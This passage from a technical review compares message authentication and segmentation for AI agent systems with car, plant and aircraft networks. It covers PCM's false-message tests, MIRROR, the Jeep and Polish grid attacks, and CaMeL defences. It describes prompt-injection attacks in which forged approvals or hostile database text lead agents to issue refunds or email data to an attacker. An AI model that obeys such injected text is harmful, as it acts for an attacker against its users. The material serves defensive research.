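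The comparison favours PCM in several ways. Ghosh devised the categories of false message, and Ghosh's company builds PCM's reference implementation. Ghosh modelled the six existing protocols (signed cards and the five below them in the table) from their specifications instead of running them, and added these models after seeing the first results.

AP2's score also reflects its different purpose. It accepted all 450 false messages about tests, web hosts and files, which payment mandates were never meant to cover. It stopped 208 (79%) of the other 262, which were about approvals and authority, but some of those rejections happened only because the test messages lacked data that AP2 needs. If it had accepted all the messages affected by this, it would still have stopped 145 (55%), far more than the headline figure suggests.

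The result of 10 in 712 came after a round of repairs. In the first run, PCM accepted 23 of 687 false messages. One flaw let a genuine approval for a $5 refund support a request for $50. Ghosh fixed three flaws, added messages to test the repairs and ran the test again. The repairs are a good reason to run such a test, but they also mean the final score comes from attacks already tried on the protocol. Outsiders with a new set of attacks would probably find more flaws.

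### Replays and outdated evidence

The 712 false messages included 50 replays. RFC 9421, as modelled, stopped 30 of them because the message's number was on the receiver's list of numbers already seen, the message was too old, or it was addressed to someone else. It missed 10 that arrived after the receiver had restarted and lost the list, and 10 whose numbers had dropped off the list.

PCM stopped all 50. After a restart, its receiver rejects every message signed before the new list began, and an honest sender asks again. When the list is full and the receiver removes an old number, it records that message's time and rejects any message from the same sender that isn't newer. Neither rule depends on PCM's log or grants, so a receiver using RFC 9421 could adopt both. The 20 misses come from how the modelled receiver keeps its list, not from the signatures.

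If several copies of the payments agent share the work, they also have to share the list, or each copy could accept the same request once. The reference implementation doesn't yet share it, so an operator has to send all of one sender's messages to the same copy.

All ten false messages that PCM accepted relied on outdated evidence. In five cases, a set of tests passed, then failed after the code changed, but the sender cited the earlier pass. In the other five, an agent wrote a file twice and the sender cited the first version. The messages were new and cited genuine records of events that had happened. PCM proves that an event happened but does not prove that its result still holds.

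Refunds can go wrong in similar ways. If Ruth Keller changes her mind, PCM has no way to withdraw her grant, which is why grants last at most 24 hours. A grant also limits the amount of each request but not the number of requests. A compromised relay could therefore request $120 twice within the hour, in two new and properly signed messages. The payments agent has to check the shop's records for an earlier refund on the order.

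Ghosh recommends that receivers refuse evidence that is above a certain age or from before the last known change. For a file, the receiver can compare the hash with the file it has. A planned extension would make the sender disclose every record between the cited event and the message, so it couldn't hide a later failure. This would add about one kilobyte per record.

### Honest messages refused and missed targets

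PCM accepted 69 of the 83 honest messages in full. It marked 12 as unproven because the sender had cited a real approval without asking the receiver to check that the approval covered the request. It rejected the other two, in which an agent had reached a web page but received a "not found" reply, and the log recorded this as a failure.

It accepted only 5 of 35 further messages that were true but written in unusual ways, such as a number with an unnecessary decimal point. It rejected 18 and marked 12 as unproven. Different programs may read such forms differently, and an attacker could exploit the difference. The AP2 model refused 16 honest messages. Eight involved delegation, which AP2 doesn't support, and Ghosh attributes the other eight to a limitation of the model.

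Ghosh had set four targets before the first run, in a planning note without a public timestamp. PCM missed two of them:

| Target | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Accept no false message | 10 of 712 accepted | No |
| Prove at least 99% of honest claims that have outside evidence | 76 of 78, or 97.4% | No |
| Never prove a claim from the agent's own report | 72 of 72 left unproven | Yes |
| Get the same answer from two separately written verifiers | Same answer on all 926 | Yes |

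A typical message with a proven approval is 6.1 kilobytes, about 13 times the size of the same request without proof. A message with three claims is 11.7 kilobytes. A typical check takes about one millisecond. The sender also waits about a second for the signer to sign a new root that includes its latest records. A brake controller couldn't wait that long, but the delay matters little between agents that take seconds to write a reply. Ordinary software checks the evidence, so the language model never has to read it.

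The main drawback is having to run a signer that the agents can't reach. Important tool calls also have to go through a separate program that reports the results. If an agent runs a tool itself, its report of success is unproven. One key signs messages, grants and log roots, so anyone who stole it could forge all three. Ghosh proposes a separate key for messages and grants in a later version. PCM removes the need to trust every agent, but everything then depends on one service.

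### Sending copies by several routes

*MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) describes a keyless method for protecting messages from a broker or gateway that changes them in transit. The sender transmits the same message over several routes, and the receiver accepts the version that arrives over a majority of them.

With five routes, three carry the whole message and two carry only its hash. Anyone can compute the hash, so it doesn't authenticate the message. An attacker who controls two routes can deliver a false message with a correct hash on both, but loses the vote by three to two. In general, if the attacker controls c of k routes, the method works as long as:

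c < k/2

Failed routes count against the same limit. If one of five routes is hostile and two are down, only two unaltered copies arrive, and the receiver rejects the message.

The method also fails if the routes all share a weak point. Five routes through one cloud provider offer no protection against that provider. Duplicate sensors on one aircraft bus have the same problem. If three providers carry two, two and one of the routes, the method still works when any one provider is hostile.

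Lun and colleagues rebuilt the message-replacement attack of He and colleagues and tested it on AutoGen, Camel and MetaGPT. Without a defence, it succeeded every time on programming tasks in AutoGen. With MIRROR, its success rate was 0% when the attacker controlled fewer than half the routes and, in a separate test, 100% when the attacker controlled more than half. Both figures follow from the voting rule, so they mainly show that the software works as designed. All the test routes shared one backend, and the tests did not examine whether real routes fail independently.

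MIRROR requires no extra language model computation. A second model that judged each message also stopped nearly all the attacks on AutoGen and Camel, but it blocked up to 44.2% of harmless outputs. In the MetaGPT test, the judging model used 35 times as many tokens as the undefended system and stopped only some of the attacks. MIRROR adds network traffic and delay, but Lun and colleagues did not measure the delay.

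The MIRROR paper acknowledges that digital signatures give stronger protection and are the better choice where the keys are already in place. A signature lets the receiver detect a change even if the message's only route is hostile. MIRROR may suit agents from different organisations that can't agree on how to manage keys, but they would then have to find several independent routes, which may be just as hard. MIRROR also assumes that both agents are honest, so a relay that accepted the forged note as true would send the same false sentence over all five routes.

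### A proposal for agents that control Modbus devices

*ATTP for Industrial Control Systems* (Sharif, 2026), an internet draft dated 26 August, is the most direct link between agent messages and an old bus protocol. Sharif, who works for a company called CyberSecAI, submitted the draft individually. It is not an IETF standard, and no IETF working group has adopted it.

An agent that wants to change a setting sends a signed message containing the Modbus command, a time stamp, a number used once, and a "passport" signed by the plant. A gateway checks all of this, translates the command into ordinary Modbus and passes it to the controller, which needs no changes. If the gateway fails, it must block all traffic, and a spare must take over within 100 milliseconds. Safety-critical systems also need a bypass that works only with a physical key.

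The passport gives the agent a trust level from 0 to 4, and the gateway requires a minimum level for each kind of command. Reading requires level 1, writing one value requires level 2, and writing several values at once requires level 3. The number of values is a poor measure of danger, because a single register can hold a boiler's temperature limit. The draft is also inconsistent, since its general table reserves writing for level 3.

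The draft lists agents subverted by prompt injection among its threats. An agent's trust level limits the kinds of command it can send, but not the values in those commands. The plant can revoke an agent's passport, and every gateway must then block that agent within one second, but someone has to notice the problem first.

Sharif requires the gateway to add no more than 5 milliseconds per message, but gives no measurements from a plant. Sharif also overstates the case in the draft by claiming that attackers exploited missing message authentication in every major attack on industrial systems. One example is the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which Sharif traces to a compromised remote-access connection. Another is Stuxnet, although the false readings there came from the genuine controllers.

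The draft puts the gateways at the boundary between the office network and the control network, which leaves every cable behind that boundary unprotected.

### Attacks that authentication stops

The schemes for agents differ most in what they do when the sender itself is wrong:

| Attack | Encrypted connection | Signed message with time and number | Evidence from a separate signer |
|---|---|---|---|
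| An outsider changes a message on the network | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| A broker or gateway changes a message | No protection | Stops it | Stops it |
| Someone sends an old message again | Stops copies taken from the network | Stops it while the receiver remembers the number | Stops it, even after a restart |
| A thief uses an agent's stolen credentials | No protection | No protection | Limits requests that need a grant |
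| A genuine agent repeats a false approval | No protection | No protection | Leaves the claim unproven |
| A genuine agent cites an outdated event | No protection | No protection | Stops it only with a further check |
| A hijacked agent misuses rights it really has | No protection | No protection | No protection beyond the limits of the grant |
| Someone blocks messages | No protection | No protection | No protection |

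Signed messages would therefore have stopped the attacks in the experiments where an attacker rewrote messages between honest agents, provided that the attacker did not have any agent's key. They would not have helped in the tests with hostile web pages and files. Evidence from a signer could help there only if the false statement concerned an event that the signer records, and a false report that a file must be run before anyone can read it does not concern such an event.

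The system also has to act on the result of a check. Ghosh suggests that software discard rejected messages before the model sees them and label each remaining claim as either proven or only asserted by the sender. The labels alone are a weak safeguard, because models respond inconsistently to information about who sent a message. A payment tool can avoid this problem by blocking any payment that lacks a proven approval, however the model interprets the label.

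## Dividing vehicle, industrial and aircraft networks into zones

A payment tool that blocks unproven refunds limits the damage from a bad message, whoever sent it. Engineers have long protected vehicles, industrial plants and aircraft in a similar way through segmentation, which means dividing a network into parts and restricting what may pass between them. The devices on either side need no keys or new software, so segmentation suits equipment too old to check a signature.

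### What a gateway checks

Many cars have several CAN buses, such as one for the engine and brakes and another for the radio and navigation. In *Exploring Controller Area Networks*, Foster and Koscher (2015) explain that gateways pass selected messages between these buses. Separating the buses completely would break ordinary functions. In one car they examined, the radio adjusted its volume based on the speed reported by the brake system. The radio also made the turn signals' clicking sound.

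A gateway can judge a frame by its identifier, the bus it arrived on, and how often such frames arrive. A carmaker might set rules like these:

| Message | From the driving bus to the radio bus | From the radio bus to the driving bus |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle speed | Pass, up to 50 a second | Block |
| Turn signal status | Pass, up to 10 a second | Block |
| Request to unlock the doors, from a phone app | Block | Pass, up to 2 a second |
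| Diagnostic command to the brakes | Block | Block |

The direction a frame comes from gives the gateway information about its sender that is not in the frame itself. The genuine speed comes from the brake system, so a speed frame arriving from the radio's side must be false, even if it is correctly formed.

The rate limit protects against flooding. If the radio sends nothing but unlock requests, the gateway still passes only two a second, which adds very little traffic to the driving bus, since a one-megabit bus can carry about 9,000 full-length frames a second. But those two requests may be forged, and a gateway with these rules can't distinguish a false unlock request from a real one. The gateway in the stolen RAV4s likewise passed on the thieves' report of a valid key.

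Dividing a vehicle's network still makes an attacker's work harder. *S2-CAN* (Pesé, Schauer and colleagues, 2021) points out that a unit taken over remotely is usually on a less critical bus, while the engine's bus has no wireless connection. The attacker must therefore also get past the gateway to reach the engine's bus. Carmakers also keep some buses off the diagnostic port, though researchers have sent forged frames through that port in many cars.

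### The Jeep Cherokee's gateway chip

The best-documented test of such a boundary is the 2015 attack on a Jeep Cherokee. Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek reached the car's entertainment unit over the cellular network. They could stop the engine and disable the brakes at low speed, and after further work they could also steer.

The Jeep's wiring did little to separate its two CAN buses. Valasek and Miller (2015), in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, found that the entertainment unit was connected to both, including the one for steering and brakes. The steering accepted commands over the bus because features such as automatic parking needed it to.

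The remaining boundary was inside the entertainment unit. Its main processor, which ran the apps and the cellular connection, could not send CAN frames directly. A second chip sent them, acting as a gateway. But this chip accepted new software without checking where it came from, so the researchers installed a version that sent any frame they wanted.

In *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car* (2019), Miller doubts that he and his collaborator would have continued if the chip had verified its software. He thinks they would have stopped after showing that they could take over the entertainment unit. This is a guess, but they were well placed to judge how much work remained. A gateway in the Tesla Model S failed in the same way a year after their hack, and Tesla then added code signing, which makes the gateway reject software without the maker's signature.

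An outer boundary had failed first. According to a chronology from FCA US (2015), Fiat Chrysler's American arm, a communications port had accidentally been left open to commands from unauthenticated sources, and the unit's firewall let external devices connect by default. An outside company found the weakness in January 2014. New cars received a fix from July 2014, but owners of existing cars were offered one only in July 2015.

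The company first planned a free software update, not a recall. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, asked for a recall on 21 July 2015, the day a magazine described the attack. The recall covered 1,416,903 vehicles, according to FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2017). The company maintained that the weakness was not legally a defect and that exploiting it required physical access to a car and a long time to write the code. Miller and Valasek needed a car to study, but once they had finished, they could reach other people's cars remotely.

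FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows how long the repair took:

| Report date | Vehicles dealt with | Share of those recalled |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 537,305 | 38% |
| January 2016 | 967,732 | 68% |
| July 2016 | 1,134,759 | 80% |
| July 2017 | 1,397,612 | 98.6% |

The mobile carrier, Sprint, acted much faster. By 23 July 2015 it had blocked access to the open port across its network, which ended the known long-range risk for every car at once. Cars with a Wi-Fi hotspot could still be attacked from about 30 metres away until 27 July, when the regulator says the short-range weaknesses were blocked. The company estimated that about 3% of owners subscribed to a hotspot.

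In its closing summary, reproduced in *Jeep Defect Investigation RQ15004*, the regulator concludes that the remedies appear to have worked. Investigators reviewed 30 complaints of possible hacking and confirmed none. Since 26 of the 30 arrived after the magazine article, publicity probably prompted most of them. No criminal attack was known before the recall either, so the absence of attacks afterwards is weak evidence that the repair prevented any.

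The 2015 repairs mostly strengthened the outer boundary. FCA's chronology lists the closed port, stricter firewall rules and fixes for short-range connections, but no signature check on the gateway chip and no separate bus for the steering. FCA began fitting a security gateway in the 2018 model year to separate the entertainment unit and the diagnostic port from the other buses.

The CERT Coordination Center's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015) had recommended this kind of design, which isolates safety-critical systems from entertainment, diagnostic and remote connections. Outsiders could not easily tell how widely the industry had adopted it, and in 2019 Miller complained that carmakers did not publish whether their cars had such gateways or whether the gateways verified their software. Miller also noted that the Jeep had never reported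 a problem to its maker, although the researchers had attacked it hundreds of times.

### Passenger, airline and flight-control networks

Airliners have the same conflict between separation and connection, but a regulator has to approve the design before the aircraft enters service. When Boeing developed the 787, it proposed three connected networks, or domains:

- The aircraft control domain, for flight control and navigation.
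- The airline information domain, for the airline's business and administration.
- The passenger information and entertainment domain, which includes internet access.

Earlier airliners had kept passengers' equipment apart from systems needed for safe flight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found that its rules had not been written with the new arrangement in mind, so it issued special conditions, which are extra requirements for one aircraft model. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2008) for passenger access consist of a single sentence requiring the design to prevent "all inadvertent or malicious changes to, and all adverse impacts upon" the other two domains from anywhere in the passenger domain. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) deal separately with access from outside the aircraft.

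Airbus objected to the word "all". It argued that threats change quickly, so no manufacturer could demonstrate perfect protection over an aircraft's whole life. Complying would require complete physical separation, without even a shared satellite link, which Airbus considered unworkable because some communication is always necessary. It proposed that manufacturers identify the threats and reduce the risks to an acceptable level.

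The FAA confirmed that it would allow no harmful changes, but denied that this ruled out shared equipment. It believed existing technology let domains share resources without giving passengers unauthorised access. It had agreed detailed criteria with Boeing for judging the 787's design, but the published conditions don't include them, so outsiders can't tell how strict the test was. The pilots' union ALPA wanted the crew to be able to cut off passengers' connections, which the FAA allowed but did not require.

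Airbus also pointed out that the condition did not protect the control domain from the airline domain, which might include portable tablets. The FAA replied that other rules covered those links. Airbus's point matters because a boundary around the passenger network doesn't stop an attack that starts from a maintenance laptop.

Eighteen years later, the FAA still works case by case. The Federal Register's *Special Conditions* (2026) cover older Boeing 757s that Honeywell is modifying to connect to airline networks, satellites and tablets. They state again that existing regulations did not anticipate such designs. The FAA proposed a general rule in August 2024 but had not submitted a final version for approval by June 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026).

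The conditions for the 757 concern access from outside. They require Honeywell to identify and assess threats and adopt effective protection, which is close to what Airbus had suggested for passenger access. The wording for access from inside the cabin is still stricter. PolicyRisk's *FAA Adds Cyber Rules for Luxury Jet Networks* (2026) reports that a modified Falcon business jet must have a design that prevents inadvertent or malicious changes.

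Some of the protection is mechanical. PolicyRisk's *FAA Orders Airplane Wi-Fi Locks to Foil Sky-High Hackers* (2026) describes an FAA order that gives owners of certain Bombardier jets six months to fit locks to network ports. A locked port stops someone from plugging in behind the boundary, where their traffic would bypass the gateway.

### Zones and conduits in a plant

IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial security, divides a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs. Zones are joined by conduits, which are links over which the owner controls what may pass. The owner chooses a target security level for each zone, from 1 (protection against accidental misuse) to 4 (protection against skilled attackers with large resources).

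A waterworks might have one zone for office computers, one for the control room, one for pump controllers and one for the system that shuts the pumps down in an emergency. The conduit between the control room and the pumps could allow only commands from two named computers. The shutdown system would accept no commands from the other zones, so an intruder who took over the pumps could not also disable the protection against overpressure.

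CISA's April 2026 zero-trust guide lists several devices for enforcing such boundaries. A firewall applies rules about who may connect to what. A jump host is a closely guarded computer that all remote staff must connect through. A data diode is hardware that carries data in one direction only.

Ordinary Modbus can't work across a data diode, because a device sends its readings only when a client requests them. The owner therefore places a computer on the plant's side to collect the readings and send them out. A hijacked office computer then can't send a command back through the diode. This resembles an ARINC 429 link, where the receivers can't transmit. The drawback is that nobody outside can operate the plant through that link.

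The guide also describes microsegmentation, which draws much smaller boundaries. For example, a controller might let a display read the chlorine level but not change its limit. Writing such rules requires detailed knowledge of the plant. In the CISA blog post *Helping OT Organizations to Establish Defensible Architecture and More Resilient Operations*, Romans recommends that owners begin with an inventory, because attackers often get in through forgotten devices.

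### The attack on Poland's power system

On 29 December 2025, during freezing weather, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national computer incident response team, describes the attacks in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*. At the wind and solar farms, the attackers disabled the equipment that let grid operators monitor and control the sites. The farms kept generating electricity, and the grid stayed stable.

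Many of these sites had divided their networks into zones. One device at each site both enforced the division and provided remote access from the internet, without a second login factor. Once the attackers had administrator rights on that device, they could get past the division by using an account with access to every zone or by changing the rules.

The internal equipment was also poorly secured. Many controllers still had their default passwords. Some could check the signature on new firmware, but nobody had turned this on, and the attackers installed corrupted firmware that disabled the controllers.

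A second heat plant, serving 50,000 residents, came under attack the same morning. Its staff first suspected a mistake by contractors working there, and investigators took more than three months to reconstruct what had happened. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the intrusion to a wind farm elsewhere.

The link between the two was a private mobile network that a grid operator used to communicate with its sites. Polish grid operators typically require this traffic to pass through a simple serial connection, so that an intruder at a wind farm can't easily reach the operator. The wind farm met that requirement, but its mobile router had a second connection, for administration, that no rule covered. The attackers used that connection to enter the private network, which let any device contact any other. They found a controller at the heat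 plant that still had its default password and was connected to the plant's internal network.

The plant also had a firewall. The attackers failed to log in to it twice, three days apart, but by then they were already behind it. They stopped a steam turbine and the water treatment system, but operators restored the controllers from backups and no customer lost heat or electricity.

The mobile network's configuration greatly enlarged the problem. If any of n devices can contact any other, the number of possible connections between them is:

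n(n − 1) / 2

A network of 1,000 devices has 499,500 possible connections if every device can reach every other, but 1,000 if each can communicate only with the grid operator. CERT Polska recommends this restriction, called client isolation, and advises plants that can't check how a private mobile network is set up to trust it no more than the internet. It found that networks without client isolation are common in Poland and believes they are widespread abroad. The open port on the Jeeps was similarly exposed to anyone who could get onto the carrier's network.

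In a February 2026 alert quoted by CyberScoop, CISA stressed that the attackers entered through vulnerable devices at the edge of the network, and that operators could no longer monitor or control sites that were still producing power. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* reproduces CISA's call for owners of such devices to act immediately. ITPro's *CISA shares lessons learned from Polish power grid hack* adds that CISA wants owners to change default passwords and make suppliers enforce the change. The article also connects the attack with CISA's interview study on why plants don't authenticate their messages.

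### Planning for an intruder who is already inside

CISA's zero-trust guide assumes that a breach has already happened. It calls segmentation one of the most effective controls for industrial networks, but warns that segmentation "is not foolproof". People can bridge an isolated network with a USB stick, misconfigure the segmentation or write rules that allow too much. The guide tells owners not to buy equipment whose security depends on isolation alone.

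An owner who assumes that attackers will get in should design each zone to keep its essential functions running without the others, and should watch for unusual traffic inside each zone as well as at its edge. IT and plant systems should not share login systems, because stolen credentials would then work on both sides of the boundary. At the large Polish heat plant, the attackers had gained accounts powerful enough to let them move freely between the organisation's computers. Security software on those computers, not a network boundary, blocked their data-destroying program.

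Owners also need to decide in advance when to disconnect a zone. Cutting a link during an attack can stop production or create a hazard, so the guide recommends involving engineers and operators in the decision. It suggests that a partial restriction may sometimes be a better first step.

None of these sources measures how much segmentation reduces the number or cost of attacks. CISA gives no figures for its claim about effectiveness, and the field evidence from 2025 and 2026 consists mainly of incident reports. These overrepresent failures, because investigators seldom publish reports on intrusions that a firewall blocked.

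The Polish attack offers one rough comparison, though it concerns passwords. The attackers damaged operators' computers that had a default administrator password, but they couldn't log in to those with a different password, and those computers survived. The evidence on segmentation comes from tracing the path of each attack. In Lviv, the attackers could send Modbus commands directly from their own computers, and a stricter boundary would have closed that route.

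### Messages within a zone and attacks on the gateway

Segmentation doesn't change how devices inside a zone handle messages. A pump controller still executes commands from any Modbus client that can reach it, and a brake unit still can't identify which unit on its bus sent a frame. The thieves who connected to a headlight cable were inside the car's network from the start. Smaller zones reduce the number of devices that can forge a given message, but a zone that contains one compromised device and one important controller is still dangerous.

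The gateway also becomes an attractive target because, once compromised, it can send false frames on every bus it joins, whereas an ordinary unit can send them only on its own bus. It can also change or withhold the messages it passes between buses. In the Jeep, the Tesla and the Polish wind farms, the attackers took control of the boundary device rather than finding a way around it.

Owners can make a gateway harder to compromise by allowing it to run only signed software and by managing it over a network separate from the ones it divides. CISA also advises them to update these devices more often than the rest of the plant. Updates to old controllers may have to wait months for a scheduled shutdown, but a device that faces the internet can't safely wait that long.

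A second gateway helps only if it doesn't share the first one's weakness. Suppose an intruder has a 10% chance of getting through each of two gateways. If the chances are independent, the intruder gets through both 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If both gateways have the same administrator password, an intruder who learns it gets through both, and the chance is again close to 10%. CERT Polska reports that companies in the energy industry commonly reuse the same accounts and passwords at many sites, so one stolen password may have given access to several of the wind and solar farms.

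## Limiting what each agent can reach and trigger

A gateway between two buses can judge a frame partly by the wire it arrives on. AI agents often share a computer or a network, so their developer has to set the boundaries in software. Three kinds of limit are possible, and a system can be strict about one while it neglects the others:

| Limit | In the lamp case |
|---|---|
| Which agents can message each other | The records agent can write to the relay but not to the payments agent |
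| Which agents read untrusted text | Only the records agent opens customers' tickets |
| Which agents can trigger an action | Only the payments agent can call the refund tool, and the tool checks each call |

Suppose the shop separates its agents in this way, but the refund tool doesn't check the requests it receives. A forged note in a ticket can still lead to a payment, because the false approval travels along a permitted route. Limiting which agents can message each other and what they can read leaves an attacker fewer routes, but the shop needs this one for ordinary refunds. A check at the refund tool can block forged approvals and still let ordinary refunds through.

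### Which agents can message each other

Restricting messages between agents is the closest match to dividing a bus, but experiments don't favour any one arrangement. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 designs on web browsing, coding and operating a desktop computer. In the main tests, the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The attacker was the user, who openly asked for something harmful, so the results show how often a system refuses, not how well it withstands forged or hostile messages.

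Some of the designs divided the tools among four specialist agents. In a star, an orchestrator handles all communication between the specialists. In a chain, each agent receives the previous agent's output, and in a mesh, the agents communicate directly with each other.

| Arrangement | Harmful browser tasks completed | Harmful code tasks completed | Harmful desktop tasks completed | Harmless browser tasks completed |
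|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% | 92.9% |
| Star | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% | 97.6% |
| Chain | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% | 95.2% |
| Mesh | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% | 81.0% |

The star was the riskiest arrangement for browser tasks, but the safest of the three multi-agent arrangements for code and desktop tasks. Hagag and colleagues suggest that a browser specialist in a star can't recognise the harmful purpose because it sees only single steps, such as a click, while every agent in a mesh sees the whole task and can refuse it. In the chain for writing code, a harmful request looks like an ordinary specification by the time it reaches the later agents.

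The desktop figures come from only 44 harmful tasks, and the star and the chain differ by three tasks. The results also depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks and none of the harmful code tasks, no matter how the researchers divided the roles.

Other researchers have studied network shape with attackers inside the system. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, cite two such papers from 2025. NetSafe examined how vulnerable different network shapes are. G-Safeguard looks for attacks in a graph of the agents' messages, then changes the network's structure to contain them. *AgentSafe* (2025) tested another defence on chains, rings, trees and fully connected networks of four to ten agents. The defence helped in every shape, and its advantage grew with the number of agents.

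The route a message takes between agents may matter mainly because agents rewrite the message as they pass it on. Zhu and colleagues designed tasks in which an agent receives a claim, for instance that a manager approved an expense, and decides whether to request payment without being able to check the claim. When they sent the same final message by different routes, none of 27 comparisons across four models showed a clear change of ten percentage points or more.

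They then let the relays rewrite the message. Switching from one route to another cut the rate of actions on false claims by 33.3 percentage points with GPT-5.4 and 16.7 with Claude Sonnet 5, raised it by 6.7 with Llama 4 Maverick, and made no difference with Nemotron 3 Super. No large effect appeared in three or more models, so the experiment does not support a general rule for choosing a route.

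### How CaMeL plans before it reads

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, controls which model sees untrusted text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design. If a shop employee asked such a system to refund the lamp provided that a manager had approved it, the system would work like this:

1. A planning model reads the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the ticket. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the ticket, extracts the approver and the amount, and calls the refund tool.
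2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the ticket in a variable whose content the planning model never sees.
3. To extract the approver and the amount, the program calls a quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns its answer in a set format.
4. The interpreter attaches tags to each value that record where it came from and who may read it. The name and the amount came from the ticket, so they count as untrusted.
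5. Before the refund call, the interpreter applies a policy to the values and their tags. The policy can allow the call or refuse it, and the system can also ask a person.

Hostile text in the ticket can't add a step to the program, but it can make the quarantined model return a false name or amount. Willison's earlier quarantined-model pattern had the same weakness. In the DeepMind team's example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and hostile text in the meeting notes replaces Bob's address with the attacker's.

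CaMeL's tags and policies address this weakness. In the shop, a policy could accept approvals only from the manager's own records, and the refund call would then fail because the name came from a customer's ticket. Without such a policy, the refund would go through, so someone has to write and maintain the policies. The CaMeL paper lists this work as a limitation, along with consent fatigue.

The policies examine one call at a time. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaMeLoT* that this makes it hard to express a rule about a whole task, such as requiring that every open incident ticket eventually be closed. Their extension checks the program against such rules before it runs, but it also rejects some safe programs.

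False data can also change which branch a program takes among those the planning model wrote in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The programs include branches for common events, such as a cookie banner appearing. An attacker could put a fake banner in an advertisement, and the program would click it and open the attacker's site. As with a brake controller, false data can mislead an agent that uses CaMeL but can't give it a new task.

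### How many tasks CaMeL still completes

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an unprotected agent's. Later measurements are less favourable and depend heavily on the model that writes the program. Most use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in email, banking, travel and workplace chat, to which researchers add hostile instructions.

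*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested the CaMeL defence on 15 mostly small models with public weights. With CaMeL, 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, compared with 2,322 without it. But when there was no attack, agents using CaMeL completed 24.9% of the tasks, compared with 59.4% without it. They also used more than three times as many tokens, the units of text that models process. With one model, 68% of the runs produced no working program.

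In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Two other defences each completed 59 tasks, but one let through 4 attacks and the other 24. In *AttriGuard* (2026), a task using a Gemini model took 165 seconds on average under CaMeL and 11 seconds without a defence. All three papers propose rival defences, and at least two of them had to adapt CaMeL's software to their own tests, so their results may understate how well CaMeL can perform.

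The rival design in *CapLite* rejects any action whose recipient, amount or target doesn't appear in the user's request, unless the user confirms it. The employee would have to state the order number and the $120. No attack succeeded, but this design wasn't very useful either, as the agents completed only 28.1% of the ordinary tasks. It also doesn't restrict the text of the messages that agents send.

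CaMeL reduces performance less with stronger models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 112 industrial equipment management tasks. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the program had to be complete before the agent read anything. If a result showed that the task needed another step, an ordinary agent could add it, but CaMeL could not. This restriction matters more when an agent works through a computer screen, where much can change between steps. In that setting, Foerster and colleagues retained at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

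### Why protected agents can still be unsafe together

Running CaMeL on every agent doesn't necessarily protect the group. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each running CaMeL on GPT-5.2: an orchestrator, one that read a database, and one that sent notifications. The user asked the agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The database contained a malicious instruction to email the data to an outside address as well.

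The database agent and the orchestrator ran the same programs as they did without the attack. But the orchestrator's program inserted the summary, including the hostile text, into its request to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treats whatever the orchestrator sends as a trusted user's request, so it wrote a program with an extra step that emailed the data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted text becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to the next. The relay in the lamp case allows the same mistake.

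The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request one agent sends another into an instruction field and a data field. The instruction field can't contain anything derived from a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planning model never sees the data field. The interpreter enforces this separation, so the separation doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

They tested it on a version of AgentDojo for several agents, with 949 attacks on each of five models:

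| Protection | Average share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL on each agent | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

All the attacks that got past individual CaMeL used boundary laundering. On the industrial tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered the completion rate by another 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

Even strong models may still need protection. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without it, but those attacks came from a fixed set. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a public competition with 272,000 attacks, in which attacks succeeded against all 13 leading models, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%.

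Multi-CaMeL's guarantee covers only systems in which each agent takes instructions from a single parent. Extending it to agents that share a transcript or message one another freely would need further work. The tests used no data policies, so they measured whether hostile text could change the plan, but not whether it could supply a false amount.

### Messages, approvals and actions as separate structures

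Zhu and colleagues describe an agent system with three structures that developers often treat as one:

- The communication graph records which agents can deliver messages to which others.
- The authorization hypergraph lists, for each protected action, every group of signers whose joint approval is enough. (In a hypergraph, one link can join any number of members.)
- The execution graph records which agents can request the action, and whether the tool checks for proof of approval before it acts.

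An agent may appear in all three structures or in only one. A relay can deliver Ruth Keller's approval without having the right to approve refunds. The payments agent can request a refund, but the request alone doesn't move money if the tool checks it.

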